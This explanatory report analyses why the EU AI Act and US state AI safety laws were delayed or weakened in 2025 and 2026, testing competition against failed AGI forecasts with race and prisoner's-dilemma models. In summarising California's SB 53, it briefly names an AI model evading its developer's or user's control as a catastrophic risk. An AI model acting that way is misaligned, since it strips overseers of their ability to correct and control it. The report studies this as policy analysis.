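# Economic competition and the weakening of AI safety laws in 2025 and 2026

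## The laws at stake and the two explanations for their weakening

AI safety laws are meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from everyday uses such as hiring or from the most capable models. The European Union adopted the broadest of them, the AI Act, in 2024. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems the same year, and California and New York passed laws on the most capable models in 2025. Governments started to weaken this legislation before parts of it had taken effect. The EU postponed a central part of the AI Act in July 2026, and the US federal government has tried to override state laws since 2025. Both gave economic competition as a reason.

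Some leaders of AI companies had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would arrive soon. A rival explanation for the weakening of the laws is that they lose support as the predicted dates pass and neither AGI nor its dangers appear.

### What the laws require

The AI Act classifies AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the act's Annex III, or if it forms part of a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. According to EduVerse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces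 the law, such a system needs a risk-management process, data-quality controls, technical documentation, automatic records, clear information for the organisations that use it, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most AI systems are not high-risk and carry no added duties.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists what every provider of such a model has had to do since 2 August 2025: draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have extra duties if their models carry "systemic risk", which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of their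 reach or their effects on matters such as public health and security. Models usually fall into this category because their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* attributes to Article 51. Their providers must notify the Commission, test the models (including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

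The act states many of these requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the technical detail. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it complies with whatever part of the law the standard covers. A company can also comply without a standard, but then it has to work out for itself what will satisfy the authorities. Complying with the same requirements therefore costs more when standards are late.

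California's law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent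 danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) describes a very light-touch approach in which developers have to explain whether and how they manage these risks. In effect, a large developer writes its own rules, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking them.

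New York went further at first. The version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) that first passed barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would bring it closer to California's, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

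The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals with discrimination rather than catastrophe. It requires developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people. A deployer is presumed to have taken reasonable care, unless shown otherwise, if it runs a risk-management programme, completes an impact assessment and reviews the system every year. Deployers must also tell people when AI plays a substantial part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, let them appeal to a human. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators later delayed it.

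### Ways to weaken a law

A law's durability is how far it keeps its duties, dates and enforcement after adoption. A rollback is any official act that reduces this durability. There are four kinds of rollback.

- Delay: the EU moved the start of the Annex III high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so in the AI Omnibus, the amending regulation that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces.
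- Narrowing: the same regulation softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to support their learning, with no guaranteed level.
- Override: SB 53 itself displaces any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that dates from 2025 or later.
- Repeal: the follow-up bill to New York's RAISE Act strikes out the whole first text and substitutes a milder one. This is a borderline case, since the governor had made the change a condition of signing.

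In the United States, the most important override is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling displaces stricter state rules as well. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, offers the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor because it lets states adopt stronger protections than the national baseline. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI rules for a fixed period, even if Congress sets no federal rules in their place.

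Bills that never became law should be counted separately. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The veto shows how hard it is to pass such a law, but not how well one lasts after it passes. The same caution applies to failed attempts at rollback, such as the moratorium that the US Senate struck from a budget bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

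A count of rollbacks also leaves out what legislators give up before the final vote. While SB 53 was still a bill, legislators dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A law that has lost its most contested parts may look durable because little in it is still disputed.

### Two explanations

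The first explanation is that governments fear losing to rivals. Complying with a rule takes companies money and time. If companies elsewhere don't have to comply, officials worry that their own will fall behind or that investment will leave, and they cut the rule. This is an example of regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere. The fear can have this effect even if it is exaggerated. Plenty of language supports this explanation. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, describes the White House's March 2026 plan for national AI legislation, including preemption, as a set of measures the administration believes are necessary to maintain American leadership in AI. EU lawmakers named competitiveness as an aim in the recitals, or official reasons, of the AI Omnibus.

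The other explanation starts from the difficulty of regulating a danger before it appears. The International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts that the California committee quotes, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. If a legislature acts early and the danger doesn't appear for several years, the people who warned of it lose credibility, legislators turn to other issues, and opponents can say that the law addresses a danger that never came.

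This explanation fits the events of 2025 and 2026 only if a forecast had failed by then, or seemed to have failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a few forecasts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in September 2024 that AGI could be "a few thousand days" away. Even two thousand days would last until 2030, so nobody could fairly have called his forecast wrong in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AGI might come sooner, and other experts doubted that it was close or even attainable.

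The laws also depend less on AGI than the failed-forecast explanation suggests. Colorado's legislators were worried about discrimination. California's wrote about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but their findings mention neither AGI nor any date. The explanation is more plausible as a claim about the political mood that helped these laws pass, which could change regardless of what the statutes say. AGI forecasts can also be used to defend AI laws. Alvarez objects to a ten-year moratorium partly because industry leaders expect AGI within those ten years.

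These explanations are distinct from the arguments that politicians make. The competitiveness argument is that a rule should be dropped because it puts a country's firms behind foreign rivals. The failed-forecast argument is that it should be dropped because AGI or its dangers did not arrive when predicted. A politician can use either argument to hide another motive, and either concern can influence people who never mention it.

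### Four observations that would tell them apart

If rivalry caused the weakening, rollbacks should come after a foreign success or a rival's deregulation, or as an expensive deadline approaches. If failed forecasts caused it, rollbacks should come after a missed date or a run of disappointing models. Timing is weak evidence by itself, because an approaching deadline forces a decision whatever the motive. The AI Omnibus, for example, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

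The reasons officials gave for weakening the laws need some discounting, because officials prefer reasons that sound respectable. The reasons they left out can be more informative. An official who believed that the danger had not arrived would have had little cause to hide it, since that is a respectable reason for cutting a law. If this reason hardly appears in preambles and speeches, it probably did not matter much to the people who made the cuts. It could still have had an indirect effect by leaving a law with fewer defenders.

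If failed AGI forecasts explain the weakening, lawmakers should have weakened the rules on the most capable models and spared those on hiring or credit, where the harm does not depend on AGI. If economic competition explains it, they should have weakened whichever rules cost the companies exposed to competition the most. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, but kept the start date for systemic-risk models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if failed forecasts were the cause. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the systemic-risk duties had already begun in 2025, and it is easier to postpone a duty that nobody has yet had to meet.

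**What happened when AI progress sped up.** This looks like the best test of the four, because the two explanations lead to opposite predictions. If failed forecasts caused the weakening, it should slow or reverse, because faster progress makes old warnings credible again. If rivalry caused it, the pressure should persist or grow, because faster progress also raises the value of winning. But rapid progress can bring accidents and misuse, and a frightened government may tighten its rules while worrying about rivals as much as ever. A new law passed in such a period would not by itself show that the competitive pressure had gone.

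### Other candidate causes

Possibly neither explanation is the main one. EU lawmakers give a largely practical account in recital 40 of *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*: standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up authorities, and keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. These are good reasons for a delay but poor ones for permanently softening the duty on staff training, which did not depend on those standards. If lateness was the real cause, the new dates should hold once the standards exist.

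Companies in the United States object to a "patchwork" of differing state rules. Alvarez concedes that smaller firms' complaints about the cost and complexity may have some basis. But the problem comes from differences among state laws and would exist without foreign competition. A single federal law would solve it, even one as strict as the strictest state's. A moratorium without a federal rule goes well beyond what the objection can justify, so politicians who ask for such a moratorium must have some other motive.

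Company lobbying is an obvious possible explanation. Alvarez reports that large AI companies and their trade associations asked the White House for preemption and then lobbied for the 2025 moratorium. However, Alvarez's employer, the Center for American Progress, campaigns against preemption, and industry's request does not prove that it got its way. The California committee, a more neutral source, states that legislators narrowed SB 53 to address the concerns of opponents, who included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic supported the bill. Lobbying is also hard to separate from rivalry, because a company that wants lighter rules for its own benefit has good reason to cite foreign competitors.

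Some governments are hostile to regulation in general and would cut AI rules along with other rules. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, also proposed a SANDBOX Act. According to Alvarez, it would allow the suspension of any federal rule that AI companies identify as an obstacle, even if the rule wasn't written with AI in mind. One can test for this cause by checking whether AI laws fared worse than other regulation under the same government.

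## What theory predicts when governments compete over rules

A simple game models the fear of losing investment to a rival. Suppose two governments, A and B, have the same AI safety law, and each must decide whether to keep or repeal it. Keeping the law brings a safety benefit b and a compliance cost c. If only one government repeals its law, investment worth m moves to its country from the other. If both repeal, no investment moves and there is no safety benefit or compliance cost, so each gets 0.

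| | B keeps its law | B cuts its law |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its law** | Both get b − c | A gets b − c − m, B gets m |
| **A cuts its law** | A gets m, B gets b − c − m | Both get 0 |

If B keeps its law, A gets b − c by keeping its own and m by cutting it. If B cuts, A gets b − c − m by keeping and 0 by cutting. In both cases, A does better by cutting when m is greater than b − c. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut. If b exceeds c, meaning the law was worth having, both end up worse off than if both had kept it, even though each made its own best choice. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

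Suppose b = 5, c = 2 and m = 4. If both governments keep their laws, each gets 3. A government that cuts alone gets 4 and leaves the other with −1, so both cut and get 0. If m is 2 instead, cutting alone brings only 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping. A government whose rival has already cut gets 1 by keeping its law and 0 by cutting it. Both governments therefore keep their laws, even though the laws themselves are the same as before.

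The same condition covers failed forecasts, because they lower a government's estimate of b. A government with no rival to fear (m = 0) cuts its law only if it thinks b is below c. In the example, its estimate would have to fall from 5 to less than 2. With m = 2, a fall to less than 4 is enough. When governments compete, a smaller loss of belief in the danger can therefore lead them to cut a law, so the two explanations for the weakening of AI laws can both be true.

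Governments also face this choice repeatedly, which makes the laws more likely to survive. Suppose that each government keeps its law as long as the other does, and cuts it permanently once the other has cut. With m = 4, a government that cuts gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps its law gets 3 in every round. Keeping the law is then better for any government that gives each round at least a quarter of the weight of the round before. Most governments probably care about the future that much, though one facing an election next month may not.

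Some writers reject these payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the prisoner's dilemma assumed by advocates of a race has the wrong numbers, because the winner's gain may be smaller than advocates think and a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the idea of giving up oversight to win "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that countries do not have to choose between security and regulation. In terms of the game, b includes the country's own security, which officials forget when they count only what the law costs companies.

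Governments can also narrow a law instead of keeping or repealing all of it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety investments for two companies, one that builds a general technology and one that adapts it to a special use. In the model, badly chosen minimums can make the technology less safe, while well-targeted ones can make it safer and leave both companies better off. In that second case, the companies have no compliance cost to escape and governments face no dilemma. A compromise that narrows a law may therefore save less money, or protect less, than its supporters expect.

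### Whether companies move

A race to the bottom, in which governments undercut one another's rules in turn, requires m to be large. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. They point out that a race occurs only if companies move across borders because of differences in regulation and governments write their rules to influence those moves, and they found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. When rules converge, it is more often because governments agreed to harmonise them or copied one another. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, notes that businesses have not moved in large numbers to countries with lax pollution rules.

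This is fairly strong evidence against assuming a race in general, but it predates the AI laws and doesn't cover the AI industry. It also concerns what companies did, while officials act on what they believe, so those who believe m is 4 will cut the law even if m is actually 1.

The competition also involves many governments, not just two, which makes an agreement to keep the rules harder to reach and easier to break. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

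Magnuson argues in *The Race to the Middle* that American states often converge on moderate rules rather than on the laxest or the strictest. Companies want rules they already know, compatible rules are more useful to everyone, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention. New York's agreement to bring its RAISE Act closer to California's law looks like an example. Such convergence can weaken a strict law even if no company threatens to leave.

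### When strict rules spread instead

Under some conditions, competition pushes standards up. The political scientist David Vogel described this as the California effect. California has a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules. Manufacturers that sell there must meet those rules, and they often build all their products to the Californian standard because one production line is cheaper than two.

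Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and set out its conditions. The government must have a large domestic market, the expertise and institutions to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. And companies must find it impossible, illegal or uneconomic to make different versions of their product for different markets. Under these conditions, the strictest large market sets the standard for the world (the "de facto" effect). Exporters that have already paid to comply may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic competitors (the "de jure" effect).

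In the two-government game, the Brussels effect brings m close to zero. A company that moves its office from Paris to Texas still has to obey EU rules on what it sells in Paris, so the EU has little to gain by cutting them. Competition is therefore less likely to weaken rules that apply based on where the user is than rules that apply based on where the developer is. The AI Act's rules are mostly of the first kind, since they cover foreign companies that supply the EU market.

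Bradford's last requirement is harder to meet, because software is easier to vary between markets than a car. A company can switch off a feature for European users or release it there a year later, but training two versions of its most expensive model is harder. Rules requiring companies to test a model before release should therefore spread more readily than rules on how an employer in one country uses it. When the AI Act was still a proposal, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that both the de facto and the de jure effect were likely for parts of it.

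That prediction assumed that the EU would go ahead with its own rules. When a government postpones a law, foreign companies have nothing to adapt to, and its exporters have no compliance costs that they might want to impose on competitors. Bradford expected divisions inside the EU to be the greatest limit on its regulatory power. The theory explains how strict rules spread once they are in force, but it does much less to explain whether the home government will keep them.

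### A race between developers

The classic formal model of AI competition, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about developers rather than governments. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

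A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is higher when skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of hostility between teams. But the team also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile,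 and more precautions when μ is higher.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

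In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

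No law restrains these teams, but a government could set a minimum value of s. If the minimum applied to every team, nobody could win by going below it. If it applied to only one country's team, that team's score would fall, while its rivals could still choose any s. That country's government would then have the same reason to lower the minimum as in the two-government game, and the more it feared a rival's victory, the stronger that reason would be. Fear of China should therefore put more pressure on American rules than fear of Europe does.

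Later work partly supports the result on numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it gradually raised the chooser's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that unsafe choices came not only from a taste for risk but also from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. However, participants risked their own payoffs, whereas a legislature that weakens a law puts other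 people at risk.

### Whether the date of AGI matters

Neither the condition m > b − c nor the model of Armstrong and colleagues includes a date for AGI, so both imply that competition threatens AI laws equally whether AGI is due next year or in fifty years. That is roughly right for a law on hiring software, because the harm is discrimination and the investment at stake is ordinary business. It is wrong for laws on the most capable models, because officials' estimates of both m and b depend on what they expect AI to become.

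If AGI seems near, the country that gets there first seems to gain more, which raises m. The disasters that a law might prevent also seem nearer, which raises b. These effects cancel out only if m and b rise by the same amount. In the example with m = 4 and b − c = 3, cutting the law is better by 1. If a belief in early AGI adds 3 to m and 1 to b, cutting becomes better by 3, but if it adds 1 to m and 3 to b, keeping the law becomes better by 1. If m and b both double while c stays at 2, m and b − c both equal 8 and the government is indifferent.

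The date AGI arrives also affects how long the game lasts. The threat of retaliation protects laws only if there are later rounds in which to retaliate. A government that expects one country to win a permanent lead within three years has little reason to care what its rival does after that. In this respect, early AGI would weaken the laws, and it would help them if forecasts of early AGI proved wrong.

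*To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) explicitly includes time in its race model. Developers need a certain number of steps to reach supremacy in some field of AI, and those who ignore safety avoid its cost and move faster. The model distinguishes races in which supremacy is a few steps away from those in which it is distant, because the prize at the end of a short race weighs more heavily in each decision.

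Models from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether greater danger makes competitors hold back. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it does not. Two players decide when to deploy an AI whose value varies at random over time, and a catastrophe would hurt them both equally. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that the expected loss appears in the payoffs for going first and for going second, so it drops out when a player compares the two. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects whether deployment is worth the risk, but not when players rush to deploy. If the expected loss is large enough, there is a range of AI values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", in which players race even though the expected result is a loss.

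In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a more hopeful result. In their model, two companies continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by changing course, and an arrangement in which the leader pauses can last. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

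They also give conditions under which two evenly matched companies do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing. Each company must expect the other to hold back, and the rate of disaster from racing must be at least (1 − g) × k. Here k is the growth rate of each company's profits when both develop at full speed, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If k is 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the rate of disaster must be at least 5% a year.

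The models seem to differ mainly in whether one player's restraint makes the world safer. In Tan's model, a player who waits can suffer the same catastrophe when the rival deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader who pauses holds back the most advanced technology, at least until the rival catches up.

A small change to the two-government game has a similar effect. Both laws survived with b = 5, c = 2 and m = 2, but suppose that the two countries share each law's benefit equally, because an AI disaster would cross borders. A government that cuts its law now loses only 2.5 in safety and gains 4, from saving 2 in costs and attracting 2 in investment, so it cuts.

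Competition should therefore weaken laws against global catastrophe more easily than laws against discrimination, whose benefits stay within the country. The AI Omnibus did the opposite, delaying the high-risk duties but not those for systemic-risk models. This may be because high-risk rules affect far more companies, which makes c larger. Politics inside the EU may also have mattered more than competition with other countries.

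Trust may matter as much as danger. *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that cannot start again once they stop. When risk is high, each company wants to stop if the other does. But if each thinks the other is too likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Transparency generally helps because a company that stops can trust its rival to notice, although at intermediate levels of trust, slightly more transparency can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Armstrong and colleagues instead found that knowledge is dangerous, mainly because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to one another.

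Governments can track their rivals' moves more easily than companies can. A legislature passes and repeals laws in public, so rival governments find out at once, whereas a company can keep its best model secret. Other governments may still not know whether a government enforces the laws it has passed.

### Why laws last or decay

All these models treat a government or a company as a single player that adds up its gains and losses. A real government answers to many groups, and an AI safety law affects them unequally. A company knows what compliance costs it, but the public benefits mostly from harm that never happens, and nobody can identify the accidents that a law prevented.

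Political scientists who study laws after their adoption pay close attention to this imbalance. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that a law lasts if it creates groups who want to defend it. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, was running within a year of its passage and soon had millions of defenders. Social Security started badly by comparison, because workers began to pay its tax in 1937 but the original 1935 law put off pensions until 1942. By 1939 the programme was losing support to a rival scheme that already paid benefits, and Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940.

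A law can be repealed quickly if people bear its costs before they see its benefits. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare and charged richer pensioners up to $800 extra for it. Opponents falsely told all pensioners that they would have to pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that laws also last longer when businesses make hard-to-reverse investments that depend on them. A company that has built a compliance department has less to gain from repeal and may not want competitors to escape the expense. According to research Patashnik cited, a US programme has a 4% to 5% chance of being changed or terminated in each of its first ten years, and about a 1% chance of being terminated. The risk falls after about a decade, but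 all the AI laws at issue are still in their first few years. They may also be more fragile than these figures suggest, because the figures come mainly from programmes that spend money, which have beneficiaries from the start.

Patashnik and Zelizer also come close to the failed-forecast explanation. They observe that a law that began in a crisis is easier to attack once the crisis has passed. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave work to unemployed young Americans from 1933, lost its purpose when the Second World War absorbed them. Patashnik and Zelizer also asked whether people would still think the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 necessary if the stock market was booming ten years later. A long quiet period could do more damage to supporters of a law against AI catastrophe, because they have no past catastrophe to remind voters of, while supporters of banking rules can point to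 a crash that happened.

Research on policy dismantling, meaning the cutting or removal of existing policy, looks at the same problem from the side of the politicians who want to weaken a law. Bauer, Jordan, Green-Pedersen and colleagues (2012), in *Dismantling Public Policy*, examined why politicians do this and how. Gravey and Jordan (2020), in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, set out four strategies from this research:

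- In active dismantling, politicians cut a policy openly and want the credit.
- In symbolic dismantling, they announce cuts that never follow.
- In arena shifting, they move the policy to another level of government, which attracts less attention.
- In dismantling by default, they leave a rule as it is while circumstances change. A law that covers only models above a fixed amount of training computation could weaken in this way if developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

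The same reasoning suggests why delay, though not on the list, is politically easier than repeal. A politician who votes for repeal has to argue that the law was a mistake, and its supporters will fight back, while one who votes for a later date can claim to support the law and blame the timetable. If the rules have not taken effect, nobody loses a protection they already have. Legislators who disagree about the law can still agree that companies need another year.

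Delaying a law can also make later cuts to it easier. During the delay, companies have less reason to make investments that would give them a stake in the law, and the public sees no results. A politician who expects to lose a repeal vote now might reasonably prefer to postpone the law and try again later. But a delay can also save a law that would otherwise have started without the standards and staff it needed, and then failed in public. The outcome depends largely on whether officials use the extra time to prepare.

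The history of EU environmental law suggests that competitive pressure alone may not weaken rules very much. Gravey and Jordan studied attempts to weaken this body of law between 1992 and 2016. Germany was already citing competitiveness in 1994, and several governments drew up lists of laws to cut. They achieved little, at first because many of the promises were symbolic and later because they could not assemble a large enough coalition. When the European Commission reviewed two nature protection laws, more than 500,000 people responded to its consultation in support of the environmental groups' position, and in 2016 the Commission left the laws unchanged.

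Gravey and Jordan found that by the end of the period they studied, the Commission, which controls what legislation the EU considers, had moved from resisting cuts to promoting them. The AI Act reached this less friendly Commission without decades of enforcement behind it. Researchers can use the theory to identify such weaknesses, but they can't yet predict when a government will exploit them. According to a research outline published by the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), scholars have not developed expectations about when, where and under what circumstances dismantling takes place.

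Some laws may be weakened without a vote. Pollex and Lenschow (2019), in *Many faces of dismantling*, argue that EU officials can change the effect of an environmental law after adoption through non-legislative acts, which few people outside Brussels follow. The AI Act could be weakened in the same way because it leaves so much detail to technical standards and Commission guidance. An undemanding standard could reduce what companies have to do without changing any article or date in the act.

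## How the European Union delayed parts of its AI Act

Pressure to lighten the AI Act began within weeks after it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In September, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had requested. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Draghi warned that excessive regulatory burdens could hurt EU companies and pointed to unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted a harsher verdict on the two laws: "we are killing our companies".

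None of the AI Act's duties applied until February 2025, after Draghi's report, so the report cannot have described the act's effects. It is good evidence of what European leaders feared. It also described problems that no change to the act would solve. ANSA mentions that Europe's few developers of generative AI, such as Mistral, needed large investments and were looking for them abroad.

EU leaders took up the report in October 2024 and called for a "simplification revolution" in November. The Commission responded from February 2025 with "omnibus" bills, each amending several laws at once. In a statement that appears as the European External Action Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, counted ten such packages, on subjects including agriculture, chemicals and defence. The AI Act was one target among many, so a general hostility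 to regulation could explain its inclusion about as well as a specific fear of falling behind in AI. The two motives are hard to separate because the Commission justified the whole programme on grounds of competitiveness.

Some companies wanted a pause as well as simpler rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August.

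On 16 September 2025, at a conference on the first anniversary of the report, Draghi also called for a pause on the high-risk rules, which Markeviciute (2025) lists among the event's main points. He wanted the pause to last until officials better understood the rules' drawbacks. The EU later wrote a different reason for its delay into law.

The Commission opened a call for evidence on its digital rules the same day and closed it four weeks later. Several business groups asked for a delay, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for one. Small companies asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). In October EU leaders asked for more simplification, this time specifically mentioning digital rules, and on 19 November the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus.

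### From a moving date to a fixed one

In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission tied the start of the high-risk duties to the help available to companies. The mechanism had four steps:

1. The Commission would check whether companies had enough support, such as harmonised standards, guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself.
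2. Once they did, it would issue a decision confirming this.
3. The duties would start six months after the decision for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, and twelve months after it for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices.
4. If the decision came late or never, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I).

For example, a decision on 1 March 2027 would have started the Annex III duties on 1 September 2027. A decision on 1 October 2027 would have started them on the latest date allowed, 2 December 2027, because the six-month wait would have lasted until April 2028.

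Business groups disagreed about this mechanism. Niestadt reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates to depend on standards and guidance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates and proposed 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council also preferred fixed dates, and the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets those two. It moves the Annex III date back 16 months from 2 August 2026 and the Annex I date back 12 months from 2 August 2027.

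Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but legislators chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed. If the standards are ready in early 2027, the Annex III duties will still not start until December. The moving date would have tied the delay more closely to its official reason. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Commission has no power to change the new dates, so a second delay would need another law.

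### A recruitment system under the old and new dates

Suppose that in October 2026 a company started selling a program that sorts CVs. Under the original dates, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, so before the first sale the company would have had to assess the program's risks, check its training data, document the program and provide for human oversight. Under the new dates, it could start selling without doing any of this.

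The company may never have to meet the high-risk duties, even after they start on 2 December 2027. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The AI Omnibus moved the cut-off for this exemption along with the start date. According to Recital 39 of the regulation, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy the program in 2029 without its maker having to meet any of the high-risk duties, while a competitor that launched a similar program in January 2028 would have to meet them all.

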